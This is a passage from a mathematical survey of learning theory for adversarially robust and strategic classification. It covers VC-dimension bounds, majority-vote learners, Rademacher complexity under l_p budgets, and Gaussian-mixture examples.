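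The same elimination removes the extra variables in the descriptions of the l1 and p = 1/2 balls. This raises the number of variables to eliminate from d to 2d, which changes only the hidden constant. For halfspaces, the bound is of order d³ log d under l1, l-infinity and p = 1/2, and d³ under l2.

The true dimension is d + 1 for all four budgets, so this difference is no evidence that l2 is easier. With 100 features the true dimension is 101, while k²d is already about a million before the logarithm and the hidden constant. Comparing upper bounds cannot rank the norms by difficulty. The same ball can also have a long and a short description, as the l1 ball does, and switching between them changes D without changing the learning problem.

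The bound is much tighter for the n-user counterexample. For any fixed n, that class is definable, because a formula can list its 2^n classifiers and use one parameter to select among them. The list needs roughly n·2^(n−1) equations, so log D is close to n. With k and d both equal to 1, the bound is of order n, and the true VC dimension is n. Any general bound of this kind must therefore depend on the formula's length.

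In the realizable setting, with tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the number of examples sufficient for any learner that fits the training data is of order

$$\frac{k\log(1/\varepsilon) + k^2 d\log D + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The first term has the advantage of containing only k, but it dominates only when ε is very small. For halfspaces with 100 features, log(1/ε) would have to exceed 10,100 log D, and no application needs an error rate that small.

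The bound is weaker if the formulas contain exponentials. Filmus and colleagues prove that, for a fixed format F, the VC dimension is at most of order log D, where F counts the variables and exponentials in the formulas and D now also counts the exponentials. This helps with polynomials that have few terms but a very high degree, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the degree. The factor in front of log D is a function of F that is computable in principle, but its values are not stated. Since the format of an l_p ball grows in proportion to the number of features d, the bound does not determine how the VC dimension depends on d. For formulas that mix exponentials with "for every", the theorem guarantees only that the VC dimension is finite, because Wilkie's proof gives no way to calculate the constant.

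A cruder count often gives a smaller bound. If a computer stores each of k weights in 32 bits, the class has at most 2^(32k) classifiers. Each classifier leads to one rule for final decisions, so manipulation cannot increase their number. Since a class of M functions has VC dimension at most log₂ M, the induced class has VC dimension at most 32k, whatever the budget. For a network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units, which has 5,101 weights and biases, this bound is 163,232, while k²d is about 2.6 billion. The counterexample exceeds the bound only because it uses more and more decimals. With one 32-bit parameter, the VC dimension could rise from 1 to at most 32, a large increase that still leaves the class learnable.

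*Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (Kinn and Petersen, 2026) derives a learning rate by assuming noiseless labels, uniformly distributed inputs and a positive region made of a limited number of pieces with smooth boundaries. If the boundaries have s bounded derivatives, the error of a suitable ReLU network trained on n examples with d features falls roughly as n^(−s/(s+d−1)). With two derivatives, halving the error takes about three times as many examples for two features and about 45 times as many for ten. The theorem does not cover manipulation, which enlarges the positive region and can put kinks in its boundary. For the rate to apply, the enlarged region would have to meet the smoothness assumption.

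### Strategic users and adversaries

The formula for a strategic user begins with "there is a z". For an adversary it must begin with "for every z", because a positive example is safe only if the classifier accepts every point the adversary can move it to. With a threshold at t, the condition is x ≥ t − r for the strategic user and x ≥ t + r for the adversary.

The general learnability theorem allows both phrases, so its guarantee carries over to adversaries. The polynomial bound also carries over, because a robust error can be written as a "there is" statement. The classifier errs on a positive example if there is a point within reach that it rejects, and on a negative example if there is one that it accepts. With the label as an extra coordinate, one formula covers both cases, and the elimination argument again gives a bound of order k²d log D.

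The bound for exponentials applies only to "there is" formulas, and Filmus and colleagues note that robust classes fall outside it unless they can be rewritten in that form. For a sigmoid network, the rewriting is straightforward. The network computes a single score, so "the network rejects z" is equivalent to "there are intermediate values that satisfy the network's equations and give a score below the cutoff". A robust error can then be written using only "there is", so the bound applies.

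Montasser and colleagues point out that if the robust errors of a class have finite VC dimension, RERM learns the class from a number of examples proportional to that dimension. RERM is therefore enough for a definable class and budget, and an improper learner is not statistically necessary.

Definability does not stop the VC dimension from growing, as the single-point classifiers showed for strategic users. Cullina and colleagues put such classifiers on an integer grid, against an adversary with an l-infinity budget of 1. In the plane, let the negative examples be (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and let each of four classifiers accept just one of the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The adversary can move the first example to the accepted point exactly when that point's first coordinate is 0, and the second example exactly when that point's second coordinate is 0. The four classifiers therefore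 produce all four patterns of robust errors. The same construction in d dimensions raises the VC dimension from 1 to at least d.

### A checklist and the known exclusions

Someone with a particular class and budget in mind can check them as follows:

1. Look for a result about the class itself, such as d + 1 for halfspaces or the bounds for polytopes, since it will usually be far smaller than a general bound.
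2. Write the classifiers as one formula with a fixed number of parameters. Trees of fixed depth and networks of fixed size qualify. A nearest-neighbour rule that stores every training example does not, because its number of parameters grows with the data.
3. Write the reachable set as a formula. Every l_p ball and Hamming budget qualifies, as do caps on single features and different scales for different features.
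4. Check both formulas for whole numbers, rounding or periodic functions over an unlimited range.
5. If only polynomials remain, calculate k²d log D and compare it with the number of bits that the parameters occupy.

The fourth step matters because the theorem does not cover periodic reach. A user who can reach z whenever |sin(z − x)| is at most 0.1 can land in infinitely many separate intervals, around x, x + π, x + 2π and so on. Over a bounded range, such as the dates in one year, there are only finitely many intervals, so this problem does not arise.

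Unlimited whole numbers cause the same problem. Filmus and colleagues give a class in which each classifier is defined by a whole number a and accepts, for every nonzero whole number y, the point y plus the fractional part of √2·a·y. No two classifiers accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. Now take suitably spaced users halfway between whole numbers. For any group of these users, some a puts accepted points close to everyone in the group and away from everyone else. The induced class therefore has infinite VC dimension for every radius below 1/2, even though the formula defining the original class is short.

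A class that fails the check can still be learnable. For example, with threshold classifiers and the periodic reach above, every user can get past every threshold, so the induced class contains a single function and is trivially learnable.

Costs that involve integrals have to be checked case by case. Suppose the input is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the user can shift its mean. If the cost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the integral equals half the squared shift, which is a polynomial. If the cost is the total variation distance, the integral involves the error function, which no formula with exponentials can express. Filmus and colleagues extended their bounds to cover this case, using the fact that the error function's derivatives satisfy polynomial equations.

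The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. It is definable when there are finitely many categories, because a finite table of numbers then describes the whole transport plan. A plan between continuous distributions has infinitely many values, and a first-order formula can refer to only finitely many numbers at once. A budget on the distance between continuous distributions therefore qualifies only if someone finds a finite formula for that distance, as they have for normal distributions.

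## How many examples are needed when nothing is assumed about the data

Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension d is robustly learnable, whatever changes the adversary can make. Strategic users, by contrast, can make such a class unlearnable. The remaining question is how many examples robust learning takes if the data can have any distribution.

Without manipulation, the answer is a classical result. Up to constant factors, a learner needs

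$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ examples (realizable)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ examples (agnostic)}.$$

Until 2026, the best general bound for learning against an adversary could be exponential in d. Two papers that year reduced it to the classical rates for every p and every radius. Both use improper learners, because for some classes no proper learner works.

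### A class that no proper learner can learn

In the coded class for adversaries from the previous section, each classifier has a hole inside the ball around every positive example it is meant to get wrong. A hole is a single point that the classifier labels "negative", and no two classifiers share one.

Montasser and colleagues used this to construct problems on which proper learners do badly. For example, the class might contain only the classifiers that fail on exactly 100 of 300 positive examples with separate balls. The data distribution is uniform over 200 of the 300 examples, chosen at random. One classifier in the class has zero robust error, because its 100 failures are exactly the unused examples. A proper learner that has seen 100 of the examples in use can choose a classifier that gets those right, but that classifier must fail on 100 of the other 200. The sample gives no information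 about which half of those 200 is unused, so on average 50 of the failures are on examples in use, which gives a robust error of 25%.

If the trap has 3m examples instead of 300, every proper learner that has only m training examples fails. Montasser and colleagues combine traps of every size in one class, which still has VC dimension 1, so no finite number of examples is enough for a proper learner. Like the original class, the trap works for every p.

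An improper learner can avoid robust errors in this construction by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers, even though each is easy to attack on its own. At most one classifier answers "negative" at any given point, so the majority answers "positive" everywhere.

### The first general learner

The 2019 learner also predicts by majority vote. It runs RERM on every group of about d training examples to get a large pool of classifiers. It then chooses from the pool by boosting, which keeps adding classifiers to make up for the errors of those already chosen, until the majority is right at every allowed change to every training example. There may be infinitely many such changes, but the learner only has to distinguish two points if some classifier in the pool labels them differently.

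The maximum number of such points depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers on which the inputs can produce every pattern of answers. For halfspaces with k features, d* is k. In the plane, for example, d* is 2 because two crossing lines make four regions, one for each pattern, but three lines make at most seven regions, too few for the eight patterns. For a class with VC dimension d, d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

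The final vote depends on only about d·d* of the training examples. The rest work as a test set, and since the vote makes no robust errors on them, its true robust error is probably low. Up to logarithmic factors, d·d*/ε examples are therefore enough, which is roughly d²/ε for halfspaces. For the worst classes with d = 10, d·d* is 20,470. With m training examples, the method also needs about m^d runs of RERM.

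### Voting over resampled data

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced the sample size to the classical realizable rate with a much simpler vote. Given n training examples, the learner repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, and take the first t examples.
2. Draw t examples from these at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
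3. Run RERM on the result.

The output is the majority vote of the classifiers. Statisticians have used this kind of resampling, called bagging, since the 1990s.

To see why the majority vote works, suppose the adversary must choose one allowed change for every possible input before training starts. Ordinary learning theory covers this case, because applying a fixed change before each classifier cannot raise the VC dimension, and RERM gets all the changed training examples right. So on average over inputs, only a small share of the classifiers that RERM might produce are wrong at the chosen point. This holds for every fixed choice, including the one that moves each input to the point where the largest share of these classifiers is wrong. For most inputs, then, only a minority of the classifiers are wrong even at the worst point in the ball, and the vote is right there. A single RERM classifier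 lacks this protection because the adversary can choose the changes after seeing it and target its particular errors.

About d* runs of RERM are enough, because d* determines how many random classifiers it takes to estimate the vote accurately at every input at once. Montasser also proved that some classes require d* runs if the learner can access the class only through RERM. With one run fewer, the robust error exceeds 20% with probability at least 1/3, however many training examples there are. In these classes, any set of fewer than d* classifiers fails to distinguish some pair of inputs that the correct classifier labels differently, so the learner has to guess which input is positive. For d = 10, 2,046 runs can be too few, whereas in ordinary learning a vote of three is enough for every class. The proof uses specially built perturbation sets rather than l_p balls, so l_p budgets might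 need fewer runs.

### The leave-one-out proof

A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri published a short independent proof. Suppose some classifier in the class is robustly right on all m training examples. The learner runs RERM on all 2^m subsets of the sample and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri remove each example in turn, rebuild the vote from the rest, and check whether any allowed change to the removed example makes the vote wrong. They show that this happens for at most 60d examples, however large m is.

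For each of the q failing examples i, let z_i be a point in its ball where the vote is wrong. We then count the subsets whose classifiers misclassify these points.

1. Half of all subsets omit example i, and these are the ones that voted when it was removed. The vote was wrong at z_i, so at least half of their classifiers are wrong there. That is at least a quarter of all subsets.
2. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q points. It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets give classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more. If the share were smaller, the average would be below (1/16)q + (15/16)(q/5), which is exactly q/4.
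3. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, if q is at least d. So some pattern with at least q/5 errors comes from at least 2^m / (16(eq/d)^d) different subsets.
4. If a subset contains example i, its classifier is right everywhere in that example's ball, including at z_i. Every subset that gives this pattern must therefore omit all the examples that the pattern gets wrong. At most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do.

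Combining the last two steps gives

$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so q cannot be large. The inequality fails for d = 1 and q = 60, where it would require 4,096 to be at most 2,609. For every d, the same comparison rules out all q above 60d.

A removed example is no different from a new one, so a vote trained on m − 1 examples has an average robust error of at most 60d/m. For halfspaces in the plane, where d is 3, about 3,600 examples guarantee an average of 5%. A low average still allows a high error on occasional bad training samples. To handle these, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a separate vote from the first t examples for each t from about m/4 to m − 1, and take a majority vote of the votes. This gives the full rate of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. For each t, it is enough to use a random selection of subsets,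 whose number is of order d* plus a logarithmic term, so there is no need to train 2^m classifiers.

In the agnostic setting, step 4 fails, because RERM may misclassify an example that it has seen. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the errors on examples inside and outside each subset. Inside, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best classifier in the class. Whether an example is inside is effectively a coin toss, so the errors outside can exceed those inside by only about √(dm) on average. The learner also keeps the exact share of positive votes at each input and uses fresh examples to choose the cutoff, which need not be one half. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class, the learner's robust error is at most

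$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. This implies the classical agnostic rate and improves on it when R* is small. Montasser's agnostic bound has additional logarithmic factors.

### What p changes and what it does not

The counting proof doesn't depend on the exponent p. It uses the ball only to require that z_i be an allowed change to example i. The proof doesn't use the triangle inequality, convexity or any notion of distance, so it also covers p = 1/2, Hamming budgets and image rotations.

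For many classes, fixing a particular p does not reduce the number of examples needed either. Halfspaces and fixed-size ReLU networks with unrestricted weights can label some set of d points in every way with no point on a decision boundary. Stretching the points and the classifiers together, as in the section on curved boundaries, moves every point more than r from every boundary, for any p and r. The class can then label d whole balls in every way, and a lower bound of Montasser and colleagues shows that any robust learner needs on the order of d/ε examples.

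The same number of examples can still lead to very different robust errors under different norms. In the 100-feature example from the section on linear classifiers, suppose the two labels are equally common and the radius is 2. Some halfspace has zero robust error under l1 and l2, but under l-infinity the best possible robust error is 50%. The VC dimension is 101 in all three cases, so the same number of examples brings a learner equally close to the best possible robust error for each norm.

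The exponent can also matter when training a single classifier. Digital inputs allow only finitely many changes. If each input has at most N of them, one run of RERM needs at most about d log N/ε examples, up to smaller logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues note that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log N, whatever the VC dimension. The table gives this factor for a CIFAR-10 image at a radius of 8/255, counting changes in whole steps of 1/255 and ignoring the limits at black and white.

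| Budget | log₂ N |
|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | 27 |
| l1 | 85 |
| l2 | 509 |
| l-infinity | 12,557 |

Much of this difference reflects the sizes of the balls, because the same radius allows more perturbations under some norms than under others. A vote of about d* classifiers removes the factor.

Many classes do not need the vote. For halfspaces, the robust errors have VC dimension d (the number of features plus one) under every l_p norm, so one run of RERM is enough at close to the classical rate. Hanneke and Shaeiri also have a bound for proper learners that depends on how well the class can imitate its own votes. Their measure is the projection number, the smallest k of at least 2 with the following property: for any finite collection of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the collection dissent. For thresholds on a line, k is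 2, because a majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold, at the median. If k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{k\,d\log k+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples in the realizable setting, whatever the perturbation sets. In the trap class, k is infinite. A vote of 1,000 different classifiers from one large trap has at most one dissenter at any point there, yet no classifier in the class is positive throughout the trap.

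### Classes and budgets that need fewer examples

The classical rate is guaranteed to suffice for every perturbation set, but a particular class and budget can need far fewer examples. Suppose the class contains every possible classifier of CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Under an l-infinity budget of radius 1, the adversary can turn any image into any other, so only a constant classifier can be robust. In the realizable setting, the learner can identify the right constant from a single example. Under an l2 budget of the same radius, more than 2^3000 images have balls that do not overlap, even counting only images whose 3,072 colour values are all 0 or 1. The class contains a classifier for every labelling of these balls, so the learner cannot infer one ball's label from examples in the others, and no realistic amount of data is enough.

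Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give a more natural example, halfspaces on infinitely many features. These halfspaces have infinite VC dimension, but if the adversary can set all but ten of the features to anything, the learner can ignore the features the adversary controls and needs only about as many examples as it would for halfspaces on ten features.

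The same paper defines a dimension that depends on both the class and the perturbation sets. It is defined on a graph whose vertices are the data sets of n examples that some classifier in the class labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Two data sets share an edge if they differ in one example, the two versions of that example have opposite labels, and their perturbation sets overlap. The adversary can then move both versions to the same point, where any classifier is wrong for one of them. A learner has to choose a side in each such conflict, and the dimension measures how many errors remain even with the best choices. A class is robustly learnable exactly when this dimension is finite, and up to logarithmic factors the number of examples needed in the realizable setting is the dimension divided by ε. Montasser's 2026 result implies that the dimension is never more than a constant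 times d. However, the graph can be infinite, so the dimension is hard to calculate for a given class and norm.

In some of these cases, the learner has to know the budget at every input, not just at its training examples. Suppose that for each whole number n there is a positive input at (n, 1) and a negative one at (n, −1), and a coin toss decides which of them can reach the point (n, 0) between them. The class contains every labelling of these middle points. A learner that knows all the budgets needs no examples, because it can give each middle point the label of the input that can reach it. If the learner knows only the budgets of its training examples, it has to guess the rest, and no number of examples is enough to learn the class under every such set of budgets. This could matter if each person has a different budget, but the problem does not arise when a single known l_p ball applies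 to everyone. Classes of finite VC dimension also remain learnable without knowing the other budgets, since both 2026 learners use only those of the training examples.

### Comparing with a slightly larger ball

Before 2026, one way to avoid the exponential bound was to relax the goal. In learning with tolerance γ, the learner's robust error at radius r must be at most ε above the lowest robust error in the class at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. For example, someone who wants robustness at radius 8/255 may accept a comparison with the best classifier at 8.8/255, which corresponds to γ = 0.1.

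*Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) introduced this goal. For its simpler method, the number of examples grew as a power of 1 + 1/γ, with an exponent proportional to the doubling dimension. For l_p norms, that dimension is roughly the number of features. A more complex method reduced this dependence. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) extended the approach to metric spaces without a finite doubling dimension. Its bound depends on the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover the input space.

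Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, found a learner that needs only one run of RERM in the realizable setting. It trains a classifier at the larger radius and then smooths it, giving each input z the majority label within a small ball of radius γr around z. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within r of an example, the original classifier must be wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside the example's larger ball. With k features it takes up a share (γ/(1 + γ))^k of the volume, so the errors cannot be confined to a few isolated points, as they are in the trap. A finite set of test points in each larger ball is then enough to detect them, and the logarithm of the size of this set enters the bound:

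$$\frac{d\,\bigl(\log d + k\log(1+1/\gamma)\bigr)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. For a CIFAR-10 image and γ = 0.1, the term k log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400.

The argument needs adjusting for p below 1, because the small ball may extend outside the larger one. At p = 1/2, a change of size r followed by one of size γr can have a total size of (1 + √γ)²r. With γ = 0.1 that is 1.73r, so the comparison radius would have to be 73% larger than r instead of 10%. To keep it at 10%, the smoothing radius would have to shrink to about 0.24% of r, which raises the per-feature term in the bound from 2.4 to 6.1.

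The 2026 results remove both γ and the number of features from the bound. Their learners need on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples at the exact radius r, and are held to a stricter standard, because the lowest robust error at r is never higher than at (1 + γ)r. A small sample size therefore no longer requires tolerance. Tolerance still has a practical advantage, because the tolerant learner trains one classifier, while the voting methods need about d* classifiers, and its output is a smoothed version of a member of the class.

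Tolerance does not make proper learning possible in general. Ashtiani and colleagues modified the construction so that each classifier's errors near an example form a sequence of points that gets arbitrarily close to that example. The classifier then fails on the example at every positive radius, so a proper learner gains nothing from the gap between r and (1 + γ)r.

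## How many examples are needed when margins or the data distribution are known

The distribution-free bounds in the previous section do not depend on p and do not improve when the data are easy. Sharper bounds hold if a classifier with small weights separates the training examples by a wide margin, or if the inputs follow a known kind of distribution. Most of these sharper bounds depend on p. From here on, d is again the number of features and n the number of training examples.

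### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension ignores how large a classifier's weights are. Rademacher complexity takes them into account. Give each of the n training inputs a random sign σ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the scoring function f in the class F that matches the signs best. The Rademacher complexity is the average quality of that match:

$$\mathfrak R(F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

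For linear scores w·x whose weights have l2 norm at most W, this is at most WX/√n, where X is the root-mean-square l2 length of the inputs. The number of features does not appear, so the bound can be useful even when the VC dimension is infinite.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, give the version for manipulated inputs. Choose a required score γ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has a robust error of at most

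$$\hat R_\gamma+\frac{2}{\gamma}\,\mathfrak R(\tilde F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The first term is the share of training examples whose margin is below γ after the worst allowed change. The class F̃ consists of the scores after that change, so the number of extra examples needed to handle an adversary depends on how much more complex F̃ is than F.

### What a budget adds for linear classifiers

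Suppose the weights have an l_s norm of at most W. By the dual-norm formula, the adversary can reduce an example's score to y(w·x) − r‖w‖_q. When p is at most 1, ‖w‖_q stands for the largest absolute weight.

Now attach the random signs. The first part of the score contributes the ordinary complexity. In the second part ‖w‖_q is the same for every example, so the signs matter only through their average. Half the time that average favours a large dual norm, and the best match then uses weights with the largest dual norm the class permits. This is KW, where K is the largest possible ratio of ‖w‖_q to ‖w‖_s. The other half of the time, the best choice is zero weights. The average of n signs has standard deviation 1/√n, so the budget adds at most

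$$\frac{rWK}{2\sqrt n},\qquad K=\max\left(1,\;d^{\,1-1/p-1/s}\right)\ \text{for } p\ge1,\qquad K=1\ \text{for } p\le 1.$$

The two candidates inside the maximum come from the same extremes as in the conversion between norms, where either one feature has all the weight or all d features have equal weights. When p is at most 1, K is 1 for every s, because the largest absolute weight never exceeds the l_s norm.

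Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) had found the l-infinity case in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, with a factor of d^(1−1/s), which matches the formula for infinite p. Awasthi and colleagues proved the result for every p of at least 1. They also showed that the complexity of F̃ is at least the ordinary complexity and at least the added term divided by √2, so a tighter proof could not remove the dimension factor.

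For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 features, K takes these values:

| Budget | Weights limited in l1 | Weights limited in l2 | Weights limited in l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |
| l2 | 1 | 1 | 55.4 |
| l1 and every p below 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the weights are bounded in l2 norm and r, W and γ are the same, the added term is 55.4 times as large for l-infinity perturbations as for l2 or l1 perturbations. The term shrinks as 1/√n, so the l-infinity case needs 3,072 times as many examples to bring it down to the same size.

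Comparing norms at equal radii is misleading here too. When the weights are limited in l2, the product rK is the l2 length of the longest allowed change. An l-infinity radius of 8/255 gives 1.74, compared with 0.5 for an l2 radius of 0.5, so the realistic ratio is 3.5, or about 12 times as many examples. The l1 radius of 4 that Shirian and colleagues used gives 4, or 2 when we account for the limit of 1 on how far any pixel value can move. By this measure, that l1 budget requires more examples than the l-infinity one.

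The ordinary term usually grows with √d too, so the added term can be small in comparison. If a typical pixel value is about 0.5, an image has an l2 length of about 0.5 × 55.4 = 27.7. The ordinary term is then 27.7W/√n, and the l-infinity budget adds 0.87W/√n, or about 3%. The dimension factor is therefore correct but makes little difference for linear classifiers of images. It matters when inputs have a small l2 length relative to their number of features, as with text vectors scaled to length 1. With 100,000 features and an l-infinity radius of 0.03, the added term is nearly five times the ordinary one.

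### Matching the penalty to the budget

A learner can avoid the dimension factor by bounding the ls norm of its weights, with s no larger than the dual exponent q. Awasthi and colleagues recommend this, which means using an l1 penalty against an l-infinity adversary, any s from 1 to 2 against l2, and any s against l1 or a smaller p. Demontis and colleagues had earlier reasoned from the training objective and arrived at only the dual norm.

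The advice doesn't always help, because W also changes with the norm. A classifier that gives all 3,072 features a weight of 1 has l2 norm 55.4 and l1 norm 3,072. Against l-infinity, the product WK is the same under both limits, 55.4 × 55.4 for l2 and 3,072 × 1 for l1. An l1 penalty therefore helps only if some classifier with sparse weights does well, like the one in the 100-feature example that used only the first feature.

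The ordinary term also depends on which norm limits the weights. With l1-limited weights, it is at most W√(2 log(2d)/n) times the largest entry of the inputs, and for 3,072 features the square root of 2 log(2d) is only 4.2. With l-infinity-limited weights, it depends on the l1 length of the inputs, which can be very large. Against an l1 adversary, K = 1 for all three limits in the table, so the choice between them should depend on the ordinary term.

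Yin and colleagues tested the l-infinity case on handwritten digits. The gap between robust error on the training data and on new data grew with the number of features, and adding an l1 penalty to adversarial training reduced it.

### Networks and other smooth predictors

For neural networks the bounds are much less informative. Yin and colleagues considered ReLU networks with a limit on the product of their layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch an input). They proved that under an l-infinity budget the complexity is at least a constant times X/√n + r√(d/n). The second term has an explicit √d, but the images' length X also grows as √d, so the comparison with linear classifiers also holds for these networks.

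Awasthi and colleagues give an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer that contains the same factor K and another factor of roughly √(dh log 36), where h is the number of hidden units. With d = 3,072 features and h = 50 units, the second factor is about 750, so offsetting it would take over half a million times as many examples. They call the dependence on the number of units problematic and sketch a replacement that depends on the number of patterns of active units the attacked data can produce.

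More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a different approach and ask when a gap between robust training loss and robust test loss is unavoidable. Their predictors output a number, which changes by at most L per unit of l2 distance, and the loss is the squared error. Suppose the labels contain random noise of variance v. No predictor's robust test loss can be below v. If the ordinary training loss is t, the robust training loss is at most (√t + Lr)². The gap is therefore at least

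$$v-\left(\sqrt t+Lr\right)^2.$$

With v = 0.25 and Lr = 0.2, a predictor that fits noisy training data perfectly has a gap of at least 0.21. The lower bound shrinks as r grows because the guarantee on the training loss gets worse. This does not show that larger budgets make learning easier.

For this class, the adversary at most doubles the bound on the Rademacher complexity of the loss. The highest and lowest values that a predictor takes in the ball around x, viewed as functions of x, change no faster than the predictor itself. The robust loss at x is the larger of the squared errors at these two values. More and colleagues work only with l2 balls, but this step requires only that the ball have the same shape at every input, so it also works for l-infinity and p = 1/2.

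However, the class is enormous to begin with. Overfitting requires L to grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), a very weak requirement in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features and 50,000 training images, n^(1/d) is 1.004.

### Two Gaussian groups

In 2018, networks trained on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity attacks could fit the attacked training images almost perfectly and still misclassify many new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, report a network that classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones. To see whether too little data could explain this, they studied a mathematical model simple enough to solve.

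The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is normally distributed around yθ, with standard deviation σ in each of its d features. The learner doesn't know the centre θ, whose l2 length is √d. If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), a single example is enough for an ordinary error below 1%. The learner uses yx, the example multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier.

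Under an l-infinity budget, Schmidt and colleagues proved the following, where c₁ and c₂ are unspecified constants that differ between the two results:

- If r is at most d^(−1/4)/4, one example still gives a robust error of at most 1%. For r between that value and 1/4, averaging yx over c₂r²√d examples is enough.
- If σ = c₁d^(1/4) and the entries of θ are themselves independent standard normal numbers, then with at most c₂r²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

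At a fixed radius, robust learning takes about √d times as many examples as standard learning, up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound also applies to non-linear classifiers and learners with unlimited computing power.

The dual norm, which for l-infinity is the sum of the absolute weights, explains the upper bound. Suppose d is 3,072, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 3.7, which is half of d^(1/4). After one example, each weight is the correct 1 or −1 plus noise of standard deviation 3.7. The noise mostly cancels in the score of a new positive input, which averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 800, but it raises the sum of the absolute weights to about 9,400. An l-infinity budget of 1/2 lets the adversary subtract half of that sum, or 4,700, from the score, so nearly every input ends up on the wrong side. Averaging seven examples reduces the noise in each weight to 1.4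 and the sum to about 4,300, so the adversary can subtract only 2,150, which is less than the average score.

The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Budget | Robust error after one example | Examples needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| none | under 0.1% | 1 |
| l1 or any smaller p, radius 1/2 | under 0.1% | 1 |
| l2, radius 1/2 | under 0.1% | 1 |
| l-infinity, radius 1/2 | 98% | 7 |
| l2, radius 27.7 | almost 100% | 11 |

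The last row uses the smallest l2 ball that contains the l-infinity ball above it. At equal radii, only l-infinity robustness requires more data, but l2 robustness does too once the l2 ball is large enough to include the same attacks.

Schmidt and colleagues left l2 to future work, but their lower-bound argument carries over almost unchanged. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ has entries of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). The adversary subtracts this estimate from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Given what the learner has seen, both groups then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so no classifier does better than guessing. The attack is allowed whenever the estimate fits inside the perturbation ball. The estimate's l-infinity norm is about √(2 log d) times the size of a typical entry, which leads to their theorem. Its l2 norm is √d times that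 size, so learning fails when n is below about σ²r²/d, or a constant times r²/√d. An l2 budget therefore starts to require extra examples when r reaches the order of d^(1/4), which is 7.4 for 3,072 features.

The argument is of little use for p = 1/2. Every linear classifier fails once r reaches about d, as under l1. But the attack needs a far larger radius, because the p = 1/2 size of the estimate is about 0.68d² times the size of a typical entry. A non-linear classifier might succeed at radii between these two.

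### Changing a few features without limit

Under a Hamming budget, an attacker can defeat any linear classifier by changing a single feature that it uses. To prevent this, *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) replaces the sum of the products w_i x_i with a truncated sum, which leaves out the k largest and the k smallest products. If the products are 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, the sum is 7 and the truncated sum for k = 1 is 5. An attacker who changes the 3 to −1,000 lowers the ordinary sum to −996, but lowers the truncated sum only to 2.

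An attacker who changes k features can't push the truncated sum below the sum of the d − 2k smallest original products. If the products are sorted from smallest to largest, changing k of them can't bring the value at any position below the original value k places earlier. Adding up the positions that remain after truncation gives the bound. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 features and the correct weights, the robust error stays well under 1% even if an attacker can change 150 features arbitrarily.

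The full method first filters out features that are not robust enough to help. According to *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for $\ell_0$-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024), as d grows, the method's robust error approaches the lowest that any classifier can achieve. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) obtains a similar result in a harder setting, where the best classifier misclassifies 16% of unaltered inputs. Both methods choose the weights from the true centres and covariances, so these theorems concern the best achievable error, not how many examples a learner needs to approach it.

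### Data that are already black or white

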